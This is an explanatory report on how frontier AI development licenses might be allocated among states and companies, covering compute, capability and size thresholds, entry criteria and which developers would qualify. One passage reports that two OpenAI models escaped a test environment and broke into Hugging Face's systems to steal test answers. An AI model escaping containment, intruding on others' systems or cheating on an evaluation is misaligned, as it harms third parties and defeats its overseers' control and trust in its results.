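# Allocating frontier AI development licenses among states and companies

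## What a frontier AI license is and what has to be decided

A frontier AI license, or frontier license, is permission to develop AI systems above a set level of capability or computing power, under rules that states have agreed on. The holder, or licensee, could be a state, a company or a consortium. No such license exists as of December 2026. Researchers and a few legislators have proposed versions since 2023. Most of their work deals with the safety rules a developer would have to meet, and much less deals with who would receive a license if there were fewer licenses than applicants.

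### How developers make a frontier model

"Frontier" AI systems are the most capable ones at a given time. In late 2026, a handful of companies make them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) sorts the possible kinds of license by the three stages of developing such a system. The developer first obtains a large cluster of specialized chips, either its own or rented from a cloud company such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon. It then trains the model, which begins as a structure of random numbers, called weights, and has no abilities. Training adjusts the weights using enormous amounts of data until the model can write software or pass a bar exam. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Finally, the developer deploys the model by offering it to users through a website or interface, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download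 and modify.

The usual measure of the middle stage is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, and 10^26 FLOP is a one followed by 26 zeros. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, gives two reasons why regulators like this measure. More training compute tends to go with more capable models, and the chips behind it are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, so outsiders can detect them, count them and deny them to a buyer. The same facts partly explain why so few developers lead. Few organizations can buy or rent a large enough cluster, and the people who know how to use one work mostly in industry and academia, as Smith notes.

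### What separates a license from other controls

A license requires a developer to get approval from an authority before it starts. Most existing AI rules do not require approval. A registration or reporting rule lets the developer proceed as long as it tells a government what it is doing, as President Biden's 2023 executive order did for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A transparency duty requires the developer to inform the public as well, for example by publishing how it assesses the risks of its models. Voluntary commitments are weaker still. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the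 terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," and under the accord no signatory needs permission to train a model.

Approval of a single model's release is closer to a license and easily mistaken for one, but the review begins when the model is finished. A developer that fails it still owns the model, can keep using it in-house, and can train the next one. In August 2026 the White House and several companies discussed a framework under which the government would review frontier models before launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026); officials had already held back releases by Anthropic and OpenAI that summer.

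In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one of the two was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A requirement to get a license before training would have covered that prototype, at least on paper, while a release review would not have.

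Smith had argued more generally two years earlier that rules that apply only at deployment fail to address problems that arise during training, such as a rival state stealing the weights from a poorly secured cluster. He therefore sketches a license for each stage, using Microsoft and OpenAI as an example. Microsoft would need a license for the data centers used for frontier training. OpenAI would need one license to train a model in an approved data center and another to offer the finished model to customers. He also allows for simpler designs. A regulator could issue one license before development begins and attach conditions to everything that follows, or license only deployment and refuse models that were trained carelessly.

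The choice between these designs affects what states would have to allocate. A frontier license, as defined above, covers training, because that is when new capabilities emerge. But training takes place in data centers, which are located in a particular state's territory and need not be owned by the developer that uses them. If a treaty licensed the stages separately, one state could host a licensed data center while a company from another state held the license to train there. Negotiators could then offer the two kinds of license separately, and a government could withhold either one.

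The US government already influences who can train a frontier model by requiring American companies to get export licenses to sell advanced AI chips to China. The most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can get under these licenses is Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), and in November the Commerce Department also moved against Chinese use of advanced chips in data centers abroad. China has not accepted these US terms and has good reason to work around them by building its own chips. A frontier license would have to rest on rules that both governments had agreed to.

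### Open and capped regimes

Suppose eight developers meet every condition for a license. An open regime licenses all eight, just as everyone who passes a driving test can get a license, and a ninth developer that fails can fix the fault and apply again. A capped regime limits the number of licensees. If the cap is five, three qualified developers go without, and someone has to explain to them and the states that back them why the other five had a better claim.

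Licenses have to be divided among states and companies only if their number is capped. Without a cap, the number of licensees depends on two earlier choices: the threshold, meaning the level of compute, capability or company size above which a developer needs a license, and the entry criteria, meaning what an applicant must show to get one. States will argue over both of these standards. Under a cap, they will also argue over their shares of the licenses, since one state's gain is another's loss.

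In practice, open licensing can be hard to distinguish from a cap. Smith warned that sprawling and complex requirements could lock in the dominance of a few powerful companies. If a nominally open treaty required security measures that only five companies in the world could afford, the excluded states would see little difference and might reasonably suspect that the five had helped to write the criteria. Still, a developer that cannot afford the measures can look for money or partners, while one shut out by a full cap has to wait until a licensee drops out or the states raise the number.

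Most proposals so far would not require anyone to choose among qualified developers. Some of those that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set one threshold and one set of requirements for everybody above it. Others add a higher threshold, beyond which only a single international laboratory may develop models. States would have to choose among qualified developers when they want more than one frontier developer but fewer than all who qualify.

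### The idea from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, US Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a national framework that included licenses for advanced models. International proposals appeared the same year. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed that an international body certify countries, rather than individual firms, against common standards. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty that would limit training compute worldwide, with the parties meeting in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit.

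Scholefield and colleagues, who collected these plans and later ones, added their own in 2025. Above a compute threshold, developers would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. This is close to an open license in substance, since any number of developers could pass.

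Governments did not adopt these ideas, and some campaigners now wanted an outright ban instead of licensing. More than 50,000 people signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. At a summit in India in February 2026, the American delegation promoted national "AI sovereignty" and rejected global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

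The companies themselves then began to press for some kind of control. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* traces the change to a series of disclosures. In April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In June the company called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing development and reported that its own model was writing more than 80% of its code. The Hugging Face break-in followed in July.

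The companies usually ask for "pacing" rather than licensing. Pacing concerns how fast developers advance, whereas a license determines which of them may take part. A speed limit can apply equally to three developers or to thirty. In November 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined American legislation under five headings: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, rejects a halt to development as infeasible and undesirable. None of the five measures is a limit on the number of developers. A company in Anthropic's position has less reason than most to raise that question, because it would be hard to leave off any list of first licensees.

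### The nearest steps so far

No international body issues licenses for AI development or has the authority to do so. Two events in 2026 came closest to international licensing, but both fell well short of it.

On July 28 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort on the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted by the software developer Simon Willison). "Automated" development means AI systems doing the work of designing and training their successors. A copy that akrolsmir saved on the first day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, and Willison counted 1,324 shortly afterwards. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI also backed the effort as a company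 (statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they want the option of a pause, with a third party to support it, rather than a pause itself. Their difficulty, which Axios describes as a prisoner's dilemma, is that everyone may be safer if all the developers slow down together, but any company or country that slows down alone expects to fall behind. Tools that could verify a joint slowdown would also help enforce a licensing regime, which would have little effect if nobody could detect unlicensed training. The letter's request does not address how many developers there should be or who should choose them.

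The second event was an agreement between the US and Chinese governments, made during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, to open a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), describes the channel as "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares this with the Chinese text, which is nearly identical but uses the term AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also reports both the dialogue and the channel, so the evidence for the agreement comes from both sides.

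Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it. Before the next round of talks in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would use the dialogue to share testing methods and set up direct alerts for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). EconoTimes also cites Christopher LaRoche's worry that, without shared criteria, one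 side could misread a technical accident as an attack. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent instead announced an agreement that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI.

An agreement between two governments to warn each other after an accident does not settle who may run the risk. Earlier talks also give some reason to doubt how long the arrangement will last. An American and Chinese dialogue on AI opened in Geneva in May 2024 but did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. As late as July 2026, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the new talks to start with basic terms such as what defines a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. A license would need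 to define a frontier model in its first article.

### The decisions in order

States that wanted to move from a hotline to a license would have to settle the following questions, roughly in this order, because each answer limits the later ones.

1. Where the threshold lies, and which entry criteria an applicant must meet.
2. Which developers and states could meet those criteria today. If only three can, a cap of five divides nothing.
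3. How the number of developers changes the risk of a catastrophe.
4. Whether to set a cap, and at what number, given the power that a small group of licensees would hold.
5. Which principle of fairness should govern the division when more applicants qualify than the cap allows.
6. Whether states or companies hold the licenses. If companies do, each may need a sponsoring state that puts it forward and answers for its conduct.
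7. Whether the first licenses go to those who already develop frontier AI, which lawyers call grandfathering.
8. How to choose among the other applicants: by a comparative hearing, in which a regulator picks those it judges best against stated criteria, by auction, or by lottery.
9. Whether several smaller states may hold one pooled license together, and how they would divide the work and the control.
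10. What states without a license receive for accepting the regime. Proposals for such benefit-sharing include access to models, compute, money and training.
11. Who awards the licenses, how long they last, and who can take one away.

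## Setting the threshold and the entry criteria

A developer has to know before it rents a cluster whether it will need a license, and governments have to be able to check whether it should have applied. Governments could set the threshold by the compute used in a training run, by what the model can do, or by the size of the developer. Existing laws and proposals use all three, mostly to trigger reporting or testing duties.

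### Training compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. California's threshold is ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to the National Law Review. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) notes that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

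ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, would attach a license to the EU's number. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal for American law, has three tiers:

- A training license for models above 10^25 FLOP. The applicant submits a plan for managing the risks, including how it would shut the system down.
- A compute license for cloud companies and data centers that run faster than 10^17 FLOP/s. FLOP/s means operations per second, a measure of speed. Holders must track their hardware and check who their customers are.
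- An application license for products that use a licensed model. The developer declares the purpose and the sector, and approval is automatic if the product closely resembles one that already has a license.

The regulator could also ban certain capabilities outright, such as AI systems that improve other AI systems, even in models below the threshold.

A data center at exactly 10^17 FLOP/s, roughly a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, would take more than three years, running nonstop, to perform 10^25 operations. The compute license would therefore cover facilities far too small for the training ControlAI wants to regulate. This may be less excessive than it looks, because training a model of a given capability takes less compute every year.

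Compute is a practical trigger because a developer can calculate it before training starts, and an inspector can check the declared figure against the number of chips and the hours they ran. But compute is only a proxy for danger, and Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that it is becoming a less reliable one. Their main example is OpenAI's o1, released in 2024. OpenAI improved it through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving practice problems, and by letting it compute for longer before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at math and coding and almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP. A system of several hundred small models working in parallel could also fall below that threshold.

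A developer can also stay below a threshold by leaving some of its compute out of the count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the count should include the compute used to generate artificial training data, or a run that failed and had to restart. If a licensed model discovers a better design and the developer uses that design to train a successor below the threshold, does the successor need a license? A treaty could answer these questions, but the answers would have to be very detailed, and each government would apply them to its own companies. Outsiders would struggle to spot a false count because the companies keep these numbers secret.

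### How fast a compute threshold erodes

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, on which a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. They then described a model's capability, C, as

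C = k log F + b

where F is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since Meta used a single training recipe per generation. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. If C stays the same, the compute needed falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

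Suppose the parties to a treaty set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP because they are worried about what models of that size can do. A year later, a developer could reach the same capability with a sixth as much compute, or about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The compute needed would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 15 months, and to about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP after two years.

The factor of six is uncertain, mainly because the three Llama generations give different values of k. Ho and colleagues' estimates range from no gain to a fiftyfold gain per year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of about threefold.

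| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| None (low end of the range) | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 3-fold (older estimate) | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6-fold (central estimate) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 50-fold (high end of the range) | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 |

The calculation also assumes that better algorithms help small training runs as much as large ones, but many help large runs more (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). Davidson gives the hypothetical example of a technique that makes training 4 times more efficient at 10^25 FLOP but only 1.1 times at 10^20. If real techniques behave like this, the threshold would erode more slowly for developers with very little compute than the table implies.

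Developers have already reached the frontier with less compute than California's threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer reported in December that most of the Claude models the company released that year used under 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026). That count includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong that calls the news very bad for agreements that depend on verifying compute (backslashN, 2026). A commenter on the post guesses that Anthropic's largest models used more than 10^26 FLOP.

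IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs on its own misses some capable models and had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. A license requirement would have covered the escaped OpenAI prototype only if its threshold had been low enough. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June, and McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently.

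A single cut to 10^25 would not last long either. To keep a given capability under license at the sixfold rate, states would have to divide the threshold by six every year, and each cut would bring in smaller developers. *Mechanisms to Verify* similarly argues that inspectors must monitor more and more compute, or monitor widely from the start. This trend is the best argument for ControlAI's low threshold for data centers, because after two years of sixfold gains, the small facility that needed three years for its training run could reach the same capability in about a month.

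States could instead raise the threshold as the largest models grow. That would keep the licensed group small, but it would also let anyone build last year's most dangerous model without a license. Raising the threshold is tempting when the number of licensees is capped, because a falling threshold adds applicants every year for the same number of licenses.

Someone also needs the power to change the threshold. In California, the Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. An earlier draft let the attorney general adjust the definitions by regulation, but legislators removed that power to meet objections, according to a California Assembly analysis. A treaty amendment that every party had to ratify would probably take longer than the 15 months in which a tenfold margin disappears. The parties would do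 better to write the yearly reduction into the treaty or let a technical body set the threshold within agreed limits.

### Measured capability

States could test what a model can do instead of relying on the proxy. The US government chose this approach in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and to choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes the decision. Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

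A test like this can catch a small, efficient model that a compute threshold would miss. This one covers only hacking, so it would miss a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon. Ho and colleagues found that companies' models have different strengths. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their general capability predicted, and worse on one that involved images. States would need a test for each danger they wanted to cover.

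Developers also cannot see the NSA's criteria. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that they may not know in advance whether their models qualify, and that the public gets no chance to comment. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes a post in which Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute complained of "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the order with the EU's published criteria. One argument for secrecy is that a developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them. But Ropes & Gray also expects that developers outside the United States, and their governments, may object to handing models to an American intelligence agency. China would be very unlikely to let the NSA decide which of its companies need a license. A joint test would have to be secret from developers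 but open to every government, including those that run their own AI laboratories.

Timing is an even bigger problem for a license to train, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous abilities are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and that a developer has good reason not to look for them if finding them brings regulation.

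Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies agree on common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their systems well enough. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text at the end of pretraining, the first of two main training stages. Developers can measure it before the second stage, reinforcement learning, begins.

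Kaplan agrees that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarizes three drawbacks he sees in using it as a limit: loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, a developer can change the loss figure by changing how it trains or formats the test, and a limit would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a regulator that relied on loss would have ranked the weaker model as more dangerous.

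Capability tests are a poor way to decide who must apply for a license, but they would be useful afterward. A regulator could test a model at set points during training and halt the run, or require a license from a developer whose small model did unexpectedly well.

### Company size

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate developers rather than models. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They compare this with American banking and insurance law, which often regulates the firm because its products change too quickly to regulate one by one. In 2025 they counted five to ten American companies at the frontier, and that group changes more slowly than the set of models.

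A spending trigger covers companies that make breakthroughs with little compute, while exempting startups. It also lets a regulator examine dangers that do not come from any single model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or a company poorly guarding a valuable training method. SB 53 uses a size test more narrowly, reserving its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, up from $100 million in an earlier draft.

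A company could avoid a size threshold by dividing itself into smaller companies. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) addresses this by counting the revenue of affiliates, defined as anyone who directly or indirectly controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control. This rule would be harder to apply across borders. A revenue test would also miss a military laboratory, which has no sales, and a spending test would depend on the accounts of the laboratory's government.

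Thresholds set in money also become less effective over time. Chips deliver about 1.3 times more computation per dollar each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify*. With a sixfold annual gain in efficiency as well, a capability that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $130 million in a year and $16 million in two. Such a threshold would still catch the leaders, who spend whatever they can raise, but it would miss companies a year or two behind them.

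Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes rules for models above 10^25 FLOP if the developer also earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. This is a sensible way to spare small companies in a domestic safety law, but in a licensing treaty it would exempt any small or secretive developer that got enough chips, and such a developer may be less careful than a large one. A treaty would do better to require a license from everyone above the compute threshold and to use company size only to add developers below it.

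### What an applicant would have to show

An applicant above the threshold would still have to qualify. The nearest thing to a published list of requirements is the set of five principles in Amodei's November essay. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

1. Risk assessment. A company would assess the risks each time it began to train a frontier model or put one to work internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
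2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test for biological, cyber and other security risks and for loss of control. The government could block a release, internal use or further training if the risk was unacceptable, following a defined procedure.
3. Embedded evaluators. Outsiders would work inside the company with "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices.
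4. A speed limit. A company might have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
5. Pacing. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The power to block training is close to a licensing power. A treaty could turn most items on the list into entry criteria by requiring evidence in advance, such as a completed assessment, a contract with a testing organization, and workspace and login credentials for the evaluators. No applicant can control the pace of the whole industry, so a rule on pace would have to apply to all licensees together.

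A first assessment would have to rely on forecasts, because the model would not exist yet. It would also need a grading scheme that different governments could apply in the same way. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) built one for the safety frameworks that twelve AI companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Its 65 weighted criteria, adapted from other high-risk industries, cover how a company identifies, analyzes, treats and governs risk. Grading documents mostly rewards companies for writing good ones, so a licensing body would also want the test results and the evaluators' reports.

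Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the testing to what the Federal Aviation Administration does for airplanes. Either a government agency or private organizations under government inspection could do the testing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three things for evaluators to watch: how much of the company's AI research AI systems do themselves, how well humans oversee them, and how the company divides its compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that an independent auditor verify that division. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute to make models more capable and 4% for other research, such as safety. A license applicant could commit to such a split, and an inspector could check it.

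Security may matter more to an international regime than to a national one, since anyone who stole a model's weights would have a frontier model without needing a license. Anthropic wants developers to protect their whole development environment against both insiders and outside attackers, and to test their defenses regularly. This takes time even for a leading company. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed its next training run by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve alignment, meaning how well a model's behavior matches what its developers intend.

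Applicants should also have to show that they could pay for harm they might cause. SB 53 treats an incident as catastrophic if it causes at least $1 billion in property damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, but it caps fines at $1 million per violation, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. That is 0.2% of annual sales for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold. Anthropic would tie penalties to global revenue and raise them for repeat offenses. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable in court for harm caused by carelessness even if they followed the rules, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company that goes bankrupt may be unable to pay damages, so a treaty could require insurance, a reserve fund or a guarantee from the sponsoring state.

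The licensing body would also need to know who owns each applicant. Otherwise, two applicants with the same controlling shareholder could take two places under a cap, and a licensee could sell itself to an owner that would not have qualified. The rules could start with a definition of affiliates like California's and a duty to report changes of control.

The last criterion applies to the sponsoring state, which would need laws that require licenses at home, inspectors who can enter data centers, and a register of large clusters like the one ControlAI's compute license would produce. A company's promise to admit inspectors means little if its government can refuse them entry to the country or order the company to keep secrets. The United States could not meet this standard today, because Executive Order 14409 expressly avoids creating a licensing requirement and Congress has not passed one.

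### Whether only democracies should qualify

Some governments would also want licenses to go only to developers in democracies. Amodei makes much of the case for this, though he does not propose a licensing treaty. He writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. In the June essay he says powerful AI in the wrong hands could be "the ultimate tool of autocracy". An army of automated drones might obey an unlawful order that human soldiers may refuse, and a surveillance system could work out intimate details of every citizen's life. Elections and independent courts give a democracy some chance of preventing such uses. Safety testing would not help, because a model that did these things for its government would be working as intended.

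Amodei would protect the democracies' lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off its remote access to data centers, and guarding model weights and research secrets. He would also stop foreign developers from training models on the outputs of American ones, a shortcut called distillation. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

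The reply is that a regime that excluded China would not bind it, because a treaty creates duties only for states that consent to it. China would have little reason to accept inspectors or limits on its training under a regime that barred its companies from ever holding a license, and it could keep developing frontier AI outside the regime. Meanwhile, the licensees would be waiting for test results. Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The stricter the entry criteria, the faster the democracies would lose their lead over a rival that did not have to meet them.

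Export controls can preserve a gap between China and the leading developers, but they cannot keep a given dangerous capability out of China for long. If the compute needed to reach the same capability falls sixfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute and equally good algorithms can reach today's frontier about 15 months late, when the leaders will have moved on. Whether the democracy criterion makes sense therefore depends on what the license is for. Excluding China has some logic if the main danger is that an authoritarian government gets ahead. But if the main danger is that someone, anywhere, loses control of a powerful system, the regime would leave out one of the most likely places for that to happen.

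Amodei's September 2026 plan was for the United States to coordinate with China on safety without loosening export controls. China seems unlikely to agree to limits on its training while the United States is denying it chips, though it might if it feared an accident enough.

A criterion based on political system would also need someone to judge which states are democracies, and a rule for a licensed state that stopped being one. Criteria based on conduct would avoid both problems. In his June essay, Amodei suggests that autonomous weapons should have to respond to court orders and legislation. He wants this safeguard in democracies too, because he fears abuse there. A treaty could ask every sponsoring state to accept rules on the most feared uses of AI and to let inspectors check compliance. China might refuse, but it would then be rejecting terms that other governments had accepted. Conduct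 seems a better test than form of government for a treaty that aims to cover every frontier developer.

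## Which developers and states would qualify today

Negotiators could write entry criteria that a dozen developers would pass, or criteria that nobody would. Three sets of criteria, each adding to the one before, show how quickly the list of applicants shrinks:

- The loose set asks for a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and a published safety framework, which is a company's own account of how it assesses and manages the dangers of its models.
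- The middle set adds strong protection of model weights and regular evaluation by outsiders.
- The strict set adds an independent finding that the evidence rules out serious misalignment, the kind that could cause a catastrophe.

The table applies these sets to sixteen developers. A question mark means that evidence is missing, so the developer may turn out to pass.

| Developer | Home state | Loose: model above 10^25 FLOP | Loose: published framework | Middle: protected weights | Middle: regular outside evaluation | Strict: misalignment ruled out |
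|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | ? |
| Anthropic | United States | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind | United States, Britain | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | ? |
| Meta | United States | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | ? |
| SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI) | United States | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | ? |
| Nvidia | United States | Yes | Yes | No | ? | ? |
| DeepSeek | China | ? | ? | No | ? | ? |
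| Alibaba | China | ? | ? | No | ? | ? |
| Moonshot | China | ? | ? | No | ? | ? |
| Huawei | China | Yes | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| ByteDance | China | Yes | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Zhipu | China | Yes | ? | No | ? | ? |
| Mistral | France | Yes | ? | No | ? | ? |
| Saudi Aramco | Saudi Arabia | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | ? | Yes | ? | ? | ? |
| Naver | South Korea | ? | Yes | ? | ? | ? |

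Six developers pass the loose set, all of them American. The true number may be higher, because each of the other ten has a question mark in at least one of the two columns. No developer certainly passes the middle set, and six fail it because they publish their weights. Nobody has shown that they could pass the strict set.

### Who has trained a large enough model

The research institute Epoch AI has identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, in a list that ends in mid-2025. American companies made 26 of them, counting Google DeepMind as American. Chinese companies made four, Mistral made two, and Saudi Arabia's state oil company, Aramco, made one.

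Many of these figures are estimates. Epoch AI calculated compute from the sizes of the model and its training data where the company disclosed them. Otherwise it often estimated compute from benchmark scores, and when it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size wouldn't change whether SpaceX's AI division qualifies, because its Grok 4 had the largest training run Epoch AI knows of, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It could easily change whether Aramco qualifies, because its model's estimate is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which Epoch AI labels low-precision.

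DeepSeek is just as close to the line, on the other side. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at

6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each piece of text and D is the number of pieces, called tokens, in its training data. DeepSeek gives 49 billion active weights for its V4-Pro model and "more than 32T" tokens, meaning 32 trillion. The result is about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 6% below the threshold. Another two trillion tokens would have put the model over it, and the calculation leaves out everything DeepSeek did after the main training stage. An outsider can't say which side of the line V4-Pro is on.

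Alibaba and Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, do not appear on Epoch AI's list. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B fell a little short of the threshold, at 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI could not rule out that 22 other models from various developers had crossed it. Epoch AI also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so both companies may well have crossed the threshold by now.

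The compute test is also a poor guide to which developers are at the frontier. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a clear lead and also counts Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, DeepSeek and Moonshot as frontier developers. It does not mention xAI, despite Grok 4's record training run. Epoch AI's list includes two models from the American startup Inflection, although Microsoft hired away its founders in 2024 and the company no longer competes at the frontier. A treaty that used 10^25 FLOP as an entry criterion could admit Inflection and exclude DeepSeek.

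A compute threshold identifies who needs a license, but compute is an odd criterion for deciding who gets one, because applicants would need to have done the licensed activity already. This would favor existing developers and give everyone else a reason to train a large model before the treaty takes effect.

### What a published framework proves

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia have published safety frameworks. xAI published one in 2025, before it became part of SpaceX. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Naver, a large South Korean internet company, published theirs after the 2024 Seoul summit. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework.

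Aramco has a model on Epoch AI's list but no confirmed framework. It could write one in a few weeks, since the loose set of criteria does not require any particular content. G42 already has a framework but no model on the list.

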